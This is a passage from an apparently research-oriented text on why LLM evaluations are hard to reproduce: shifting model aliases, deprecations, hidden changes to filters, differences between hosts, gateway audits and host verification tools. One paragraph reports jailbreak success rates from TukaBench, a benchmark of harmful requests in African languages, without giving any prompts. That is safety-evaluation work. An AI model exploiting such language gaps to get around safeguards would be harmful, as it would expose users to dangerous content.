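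In the study described earlier, Contreras collected about 80% of the answers labelled "DeepSeek R1" through the companion alias `deepseek-reasoner`, which stopped pointing to an R1 model on 21 August 2025. Contreras also tested GPT-5.4 Nano, whose snapshot dates from March 2026. If Contreras tested DeepSeek at around the same time, most of the "R1" answers came from V3.2 or V4-Flash.

DeepSeek planned to end both aliases on 24 July 2026. Their replacements have version numbers in their names, but DeepSeek has also changed which models these names point to. `deepseek-v4-flash` pointed to three models in 139 days. It first pointed to a preview model, then from 31 July to a version with new post-training, and from 10 September to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. The newest name, `deepseek-flash`, switched to an updated model on 17 October, five weeks after its introduction.

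### GPT-5 from the system card to the API

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in Abraham and Bucknall's sample. OpenAI published a 40-page system card (a report on a model's safety tests) with scores for several variants and categories of harm.

The GPT-5 system card reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers the alias `gpt-5` and the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't identify the dated snapshot behind its scores, so an auditor trying to reproduce them has to guess which one to test. If the auditor picks `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and gets a different score, the cause could be a different model, a different setting or a later change to the service.

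Naming the snapshot in the system card would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI itself supplies the model name returned with each answer, and customers can't inspect the weights, hidden instructions or filters behind it. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service rather than to particular snapshots, so the auditor also can't tell which rules applied to the model in the original tests.

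Anyone who wants to repeat the tests also has limited time. OpenAI has scheduled both `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07` to shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in the snapshot's name. After that, the public will no longer be able to use the standard API to test the model that the system card describes.

### What each developer promises

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". Snapshots of older models are easy to recognise by the date in their names. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists "all available snapshots and aliases" together. The only entry is `gpt-6-astra`, and the list doesn't show whether that name is a snapshot or an alias.

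OpenAI also updates models under existing product names, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. A page that shows where an alias points today doesn't help with a study from last year. In the thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for the dates of past moves, and another user replied that OpenAI had moved some audio aliases without announcing it. This is one user's account, but it shows that the dates were hard to find.

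OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get only two weeks. The schedule on the same page doesn't always follow this policy. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice for general-purpose models instead of six. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period.

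Anthropic is clearer about versions and guarantees in *Model IDs and versioning* that the underlying model stays constant for as long as its ID exists. The guarantee doesn't cover the aliases that Anthropic accepts for some earlier models. IDs have had no dates since the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-opus-4-7` is a fixed version, while `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias for `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release.

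Anthropic gives less notice than OpenAI. In *Model deprecations*, it promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it gave 60 or 61 days for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. But it lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. For example, Anthropic doesn't expect to retire Claude Opus 5 before 24 July 2027.

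Researchers disagree about whether Google's identifiers count as snapshots. Rhodes and Singer (2026, *BMMS*) used `gemini-3.7-flash` as one of the judges in a study of how well models follow published rules. They call the name "a version label rather than a snapshot" because Google publishes no dated identifiers. Abraham and Bucknall accept an undated identifier if the provider documents that it is stable, which is why they credit Anthropic.

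Their rule is better, because a date shows only when a version appeared, while the tester needs a promise that the name will keep pointing to the same version. Under Rhodes and Singer's rule, `claude-opus-4-7` would be only a label too, despite Anthropic's guarantee. Abraham and Bucknall quote Google's cloud documentation as saying that an "auto-updated alias" always points to the latest stable model. This implies that Google's other model names don't switch to new models automatically, but it doesn't guarantee that the model behind each name never changes.

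xAI also exposes versioned identifiers, but its safety documents name only model families. It scores 15 points, the same as DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek gave three months' notice for `deepseek-chat`, but other models have disappeared much faster. It released an experimental vision model on 21 August 2026 and retired it 20 days later, when V4.1 Flash came out.

### What a snapshot leaves open

A provider can change the hidden instructions, filters and routing around a model while keeping the same name and weights. Abraham and Bucknall also list search and other tools, the tokenizer and the amount of computing allowed per answer among the things that can change.

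If a provider adds a hidden instruction to be brief, every measurement of answer length shifts, and the number of warnings and apologies may shift too. A stricter filter raises the refusal rate without changing the model. A new routing rule may send some prompts to a different model. Lower numerical precision slightly changes the calculation of every token. Anthropic's guarantee covers only "the underlying model". OpenAI promises more broadly that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but doesn't define how much variation that allows.

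Different hosts can serve the same model differently. By default, Azure runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't apply. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses each model's numerical precision. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

The API can also change. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings for all models in the API version dated 21 October 2026. To repeat a study of an older Claude model at temperature 0, a tester has to use an earlier API version.

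Providers have good reasons for some of these changes. If someone discovers a prompt that makes a model give instructions for making a weapon, the provider can't wait for the next model to block it. Attackers could easily get around the new filter if old snapshots were exempt, and publishing the filter's rules would also help them. These risks justify making the change quickly and keeping its details secret, but the provider could still publish the date and the type of component that changed.

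Cost is a weaker reason for secrecy. Running a model at lower precision takes less memory, so the same chips can serve more customers, and flexible routing helps prevent overload. Customers may get lower prices and faster answers, but they are also paying for a particular model. Together AI's disclosures show that a host can state the precision and stay in business.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to report changes. A large shift in capability or refusals would trigger a new safety evaluation, and a smaller measurable drift would require updated documentation. Any change to the components around the model would require a log entry within a fixed period. They expect providers to object to the cost and lost flexibility, and warn that a provider could keep behaviour stable on the test prompts while it drifts elsewhere. The log would help testers most, because they could compare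 its dates with their own data without relying on anyone's threshold for a large change.

### Losing models part-way through a study

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether harmful requests in seven African languages get past models' safeguards. It includes several generations from the same model families to test whether newer models are safer. xAI deprecated Grok-3 and Grok-4 during the work, so the paper reports only the results already collected for those two.

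Harmful requests in English succeeded 32.8% of the time with Grok-3, 23.1% with Grok-4 and 17.9% with Grok-4.3. In the African languages, the rates were 31.5%, 9.0% and 11.6%, so the newest model did slightly worse than the one before it. A researcher who wants to check whether that last difference holds with new prompts can still test Grok-4.3 but no longer has the same access to Grok-4. Akinode and colleagues also had native speakers label 1,500 answers, 600 of them from Grok-3 and Grok-4, to check the language model that did the scoring.

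Retirement dates can also differ between providers of the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. For Cohere's Command R from March 2024, the gap was 338 days. Anthropic says that Bedrock and Google's platform set their own schedules.

If another platform retires the model later, the tester has more time, but the repeat then runs on a different endpoint, and any difference in the results could come from the host. Parikh's census apparently included Claude 3 Haiku in July 2026, three months after Anthropic had retired it. If so, the answers came from another platform, such as Bedrock, and by October the model was no longer available there either.

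Even carefully pinned models can become unavailable. Rhodes and Singer used dated snapshots wherever the provider offered them. The models they tested included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and their main judge was `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. Anthropic's API dropped Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. GPT-4o is due to be withdrawn on 14 January 2027, and the judge on 22 January.

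Losing the judge affects later studies even if they test only new models. When Rhodes and Singer scored the same stored answers with three different judges, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but one model's compliance score varied by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. A future tester with a new judge could therefore mistake a stricter judge for a decline in compliance. Because Rhodes and Singer kept all the answers and the exact prompts to the judge, others can at least rescore the old answers with the new judge.

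Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies", promises to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Testers have more options with open weights. When the host Baseten withdrew DeepSeek R1 from its shared API, it invited customers who wanted the same weights to get in touch in its notice *Model API Deprecation (DeepSeek R1 0528)*. Testers could also download the weights and run them independently.

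Usage quotas can prevent researchers from testing a model that is still active. Rhodes and Singer had to leave out Gemini 2.5 Pro after quotas blocked 544 of the 546 requests that reached Google.

### Terms that restrict benchmarking

A tester may also need permission to run a comparison. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly, prohibiting use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses that serve competing products. Abraham and Bucknall argue that these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking, and they score both kinds of restriction the same way.

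Treating the two alike probably overstates the legal obstacle for academic testers, who don't sell competing models. Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude as evidence that the clauses have consequences. Press reports linked that decision partly to benchmarking. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. The risk is greater for researchers at a company that trains its own models.

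Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms, a phrase that could cover all benchmarking or only the competitive kind. Akinode and colleagues ran their open-weight models through Together AI, so the clause has not kept academic benchmarks off the service. Still, a vague clause gives a provider grounds to cut off a tester whose results it dislikes. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest, possibly on condition that the tester publishes the method, has no commercial aim and notifies the provider.

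Cohere has the highest percentage on the scorecard but also the most explicit ban, so a developer can be open about its documents without being open to testing. Its maximum is 35 points because it has no comparable chatbot, and it scored 22, or 62.9%, slightly above OpenAI's 62.2%.

### Content hashes

Replicate identifies models more precisely than any other company in the sample. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short string calculated from the deployed files that changes if even one bit of a file changes. Older versions stay available under their hashes, so a tester can record the hash with the results and request the same files later. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that providers could tie names to fixed versions if they chose to.

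This counts for little in the scorecard. Replicate scores three out of four, the same as five other hosts, because any immutable identifier earns the same point on the relevant question.

Developers of closed models could publish a hash of their weights without releasing the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. If OpenAI had printed a hash in the GPT-5 system card and returned the same hash with every API answer, an auditor would have known which snapshot to test. A second hash could cover the hidden instructions and filters, so that auditors could tell when those changed.

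A recorded hash doesn't let an evaluator verify what Replicate serves, however, though Abraham and Bucknall suggest it does. The customer gets the hash from the provider and can't calculate it from the model's answers, so a dishonest or careless provider could return the right hash while running different files. Ruling that out would take an outside inspector with access to the servers, or hardware that can prove which files it has loaded. Without either, a tester can compare log probabilities over time, which may reveal a change that the provider's identifiers don't show.

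## One set of weights on many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, every host can download the same files, but customers' answers still depend on how each host runs them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it is an open-weight reasoning model whose reasoning effort users can adjust. By the middle of the month, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts, had tested it on 11 hosts with AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems. Each host ran the whole set 32 times at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, gives the median scores, and those from 20 August, after some hosts had fixed faults:

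| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex AI | not tested | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not shown |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail trailed the leaders by a single problem. Azure's 13-point gap is too large to be luck, because the standard error of its average over 32 runs is at most 1.3 points. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium effort. A tester who used Azure before the fix would have unknowingly compared a medium-effort model with high-effort ones.

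CompactifAI's score has a different explanation. The company sells "highly-compressed versions" of open models, so it was not serving the weights that OpenAI published. Excluding CompactifAI, the first scores range from 80.0% to 93.3%.

Willison found no explanation for Amazon's low maths score. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by Durner, cites results in which Amazon's Bedrock service also trailed the leading host by 6.3 points on science questions and 4.9 on following instructions. Durner also ran security evaluations on the smaller gpt-oss-20b with two setups, one using a consumer graphics card and Hugging Face's Transformers software, and the other a data-centre chip and vLLM. Some results differed by 10 points or more, but because both the hardware and the software changed, we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered.

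### Testing whether a host's text matches the reference

Benchmark scores reveal only differences that change the number of correct answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the host and to a reference copy of the published weights, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The test then measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. From these counts it computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

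MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

*S* is the average similarity over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the host runs the same model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, so the distance should be near zero.

Suppose the reference returns the tree names pine, pine and pear, and the host returns palm, palm and pear. Identical words match in all four positions, and any two different words here match only in the letter "p". The average similarity is 2 within each set and 12/9 between the sets, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 12/9 ≈ 1.33.

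A permutation test, like the one for log probabilities, shows whether chance could produce a distance this large. Of the 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, 12 give a distance of 1.33, so the p-value is 0.6 and the three answers per source don't show that the sources differ. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers each, which gave the test a median power of 77.4% in simulations for detecting reduced numerical precision or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written).

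In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the weights at full precision and at 16 bits, and failed it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed:

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
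| Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI, Anyscale | 13 | 0 |

Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so others can check the method.

Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity model's answers also seemed less varied than the reference's, which would matter in a study like Parikh's census, where variety affects the score. But a different distribution of answers is not necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

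A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Chauvin and colleagues found that this test misses small changes to a model's weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that resell commercial models, and also warns that a pass does not certify that a service runs the model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sampled. Each audit costs less than a dollar in API fees, but the tester also needs a machine that can run the reference weights.

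### Ten gateways under GateScope

With closed models, a tester has no weights to run and must use the developer's own API as the reference. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did this for ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. It takes four measurements:

- Response content. GateScope sends maths, science, history and geography questions and requires the reasoning steps and the answer in a fixed format. A classifier then judges from features such as correctness, length and number of steps whether the claimed model wrote the reply.
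- Memory. In a 25-turn conversation, the model has to remember an identity and a favourite toy, which the user changes halfway through.
- Billing. GateScope compares the charge with the published price of the tokens used.
- Response time. GateScope measures how much it varies across repeats of the same request.

Lin and colleagues trained the classifiers on 24 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 12 answers to each of 55 questions. On answers held back from training, the average F1 score was 0.932. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that the classifier identifies with the share of its identifications that are right, and 1 is perfect. The gateway tests used the 12 most useful questions per model, and with those the average was 0.968. The classifiers never mistook any of five new models for one of the 24.

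| Measure | Official API | Range across gateways |
|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5" answers classified as GPT-5 | 97% | 13% to 97% |
| Memory checks passed by GPT-4o, out of 15 | 15 | 6 to 15 |
| Overcharge for GPT-4o | 0% | 0% to 63% |
| Standard deviation of GPT-4o's response time on maths, divided by the mean | 0.63 | 0.25 to 1.10 |

Lin and colleagues interpret a low recognition rate as a possible sign that a gateway had substituted another model. The evidence is stronger at some gateways than at others. At one, the classifiers recognised only 35% of GPT-5's answers and 39% of o3's, but at least 78% of every other model's. If the gateway had replaced those two models, that would explain this pattern well.

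At the gateway with the 13% figure, no model's rate exceeded 63%. The gateway might have replaced each of its models some of the time, or a hidden instruction added to every request might have changed the length and layout of the answers. The classifiers can't distinguish between these explanations.

Differences from the official service can also look like improvements. GPT-4o mini passed 13 of 15 memory checks at one gateway but only 8 through OpenAI's own API. A researcher using that gateway would still have attributed the better memory to the wrong product. Lin and colleagues hide the gateways' names and describe the results as a snapshot, so a tester can't look up a particular gateway and has to run the comparison again. Eight of the ten gateways, including the one with the 13% figure, charged exactly what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, so a correct bill isn't evidence that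 a gateway served the correct model.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Calling the developer's API directly avoids the gateway but doesn't guarantee uniform service. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded answers in August and September 2025.

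The best-documented bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. On Bedrock the peak was 0.18%, and on Vertex AI the share stayed below 0.0004%. Testers who sent the same prompts to Sonnet 4 on different platforms on 31 August could therefore have received noticeably different results.

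The other two bugs did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. One, which began on 25 August, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The other came from a fault in the software that prepares models to run on Google's TPU chips, and sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this fault for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic does not say what share of requests either bug affected.

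The routing bug affected some users much more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the bug had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. In a study of four-turn conversations, a bug like this could degrade one whole conversation and leave the next one normal, so the turns would not be independent evidence about the model.

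Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fleet study would probably have missed it too. If the wrong servers raised agreement with mistaken claims by 20 points and handled 16% of requests, the average would rise by 3.2 points. With the 816 prompts in the running example, a study can reliably detect only shifts of 5 points or more.

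Deliberate changes can have similar effects. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting the model's final responses to 100 words. Later tests showed a 3% drop in quality for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

### Host verification in 2026

Developers of open-weight models have a commercial reason to check hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. OpenAI added a compatibility test to the gpt-oss code in 2025. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, published a tool for comparing hosts. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) announced an extension of the tool. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the tool sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares its tool calls (requests to run an outside program such as a search) with those from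 Moonshot's own API.

In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's standard API and 1,703 through Fireworks, 13% fewer. All of these calls were valid, so a test that checked only their format would have missed the difference. The model made 1,984 calls through Moonshot's faster "Turbo" endpoint, which suggests that a gap of a few dozen is normal.

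Identical weights can also behave differently because of the chat template, a file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using only copies of Kimi K2 whose templates date from after a certain update. A tester who hosts a model therefore needs to record the versions of both the template and the weights.

Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of earlier complaints about benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings, so the verifier first checks that a host enforces the right ones. It then tests image reading, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but it also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with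 the companies it would rank.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a more independent index, which compares each endpoint with a reference copy of the official weights that the company runs itself. Its three tests cover tool calls, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. For gpt-oss-120b, some endpoints scored 22% on tool calls while the reference scored 37%, and some produced far fewer reasoning tokens at the same setting. For GLM-5.2, the strictest limits on output length cut the score on hard questions to half the reference score or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

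Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* counts an endpoint as matching if its 95% interval includes the reference score. A noisy endpoint can therefore pass because its interval is wide. The results also describe endpoints only at the time of testing, and hosts can change their software afterwards.

The later figures in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, from version 1.1 of the index, cover 15 hosts. Accuracy ranges from 78% of the reference at Google Vertex AI to 104% at Amazon, with a median of 98%. In August 2025, Amazon had one of the lowest scores and Together AI, now at 81%, had one of the highest. The tests have changed since then, so these shifts don't prove that either host changed, but an old ranking is a poor basis for choosing a host today.

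All these programmes measure skill, but a tester needs to compare hosts on the behaviour under study. An endpoint that matches the reference on tool calls and hard questions may still have a filter that changes how often it refuses requests. A strict limit on output length, however, hardly matters if the model does not reason first and only has to answer with one word.

### Pinning one host or sampling several

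Each unit in a fleet study is a language model on a particular host at a particular date. The additive model therefore needs another term, *H*, for the host's effect on that language model. If each model runs on only one host, the tester can't separate *H* from the model's own effect, *M*.

Pinning each model to one host makes sense when a study compares models. Pinning keeps *H* constant throughout but doesn't remove it. For a closed model, the developer's own API is usually the best choice, because the claim is about that product. For an open-weight model, the tester can pick a host that recently matched the reference and confirm the match with a small sample of the study's own prompts.

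A host's reliability matters as well as its accuracy. DeepInfra's gpt-oss-120b endpoint reached 98% of the reference accuracy in Artificial Analysis's figures but failed 31.6% of requests, which would leave many gaps in the results or require many retries.

Running all the open-weight models on the same host doesn't cancel the host's effect, because a host can serve one model faithfully and another badly. In Gao and colleagues' tests, both of Groq's Llama 3 endpoints passed and both of its Llama 3.1 endpoints failed. Comparing the two generations on Groq would have mixed differences between the models with differences in how Groq ran them.

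Sampling several hosts is better when the claim is about what customers of a model receive. The 15 accuracy figures for gpt-oss-120b have a standard deviation of 7.4 points, part of which is measurement noise. If a tester picks one host at random and uses its score to represent all 15, the standard error from the choice of host is 7.2 points, however many prompts the tester sends. Averaging the scores of three hosts reduces it to 3.8 points, and averaging five reduces it to 2.7.

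Three hosts are too few to estimate how much a single model's results vary between hosts. As with three repeats, the true standard deviation could be from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. Testing ten models on three hosts each and pooling the results narrows this range to between 0.77 and 1.4 times. Pooling assumes that results vary between hosts by the same amount for every model, which is doubtful, since the hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed more closely than those of gpt-oss-120b.

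The tester also has to subtract the noise between repeats from the measured spread between hosts, or identical hosts will seem to differ. With the repeat variance from the running example, detecting a 5-point difference between two hosts takes about 754 prompts per host, even if the difference is the same on every prompt. That is almost as many as comparing two models takes, so measuring the host effect on a few models instead of all of them saves many prompts.

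If a gateway chooses the host, the measured rate is an average across hosts, weighted by each host's share of the requests. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken claims 40% of the time on one host and 60% on another. If the gateway divides requests equally in July, the measured rate is 50%. If it sends 80% of them to the first host in October, the rate falls to 44%, although the model behaves the same on each host as it did in July. Repeats of the same prompt may also differ because they ran on different hosts, which makes the model look less consistent than it is.

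If the gateway reports which host answered, the tester can record the host for each answer, estimate a rate for each host and combine the rates in the same proportions at both dates. This works only if each host answered enough of the prompts. If the gateway neither reports the host nor allows pinning, the tester can't separate the effects of the model from those of the routing, and the finding applies only to that gateway on those dates.
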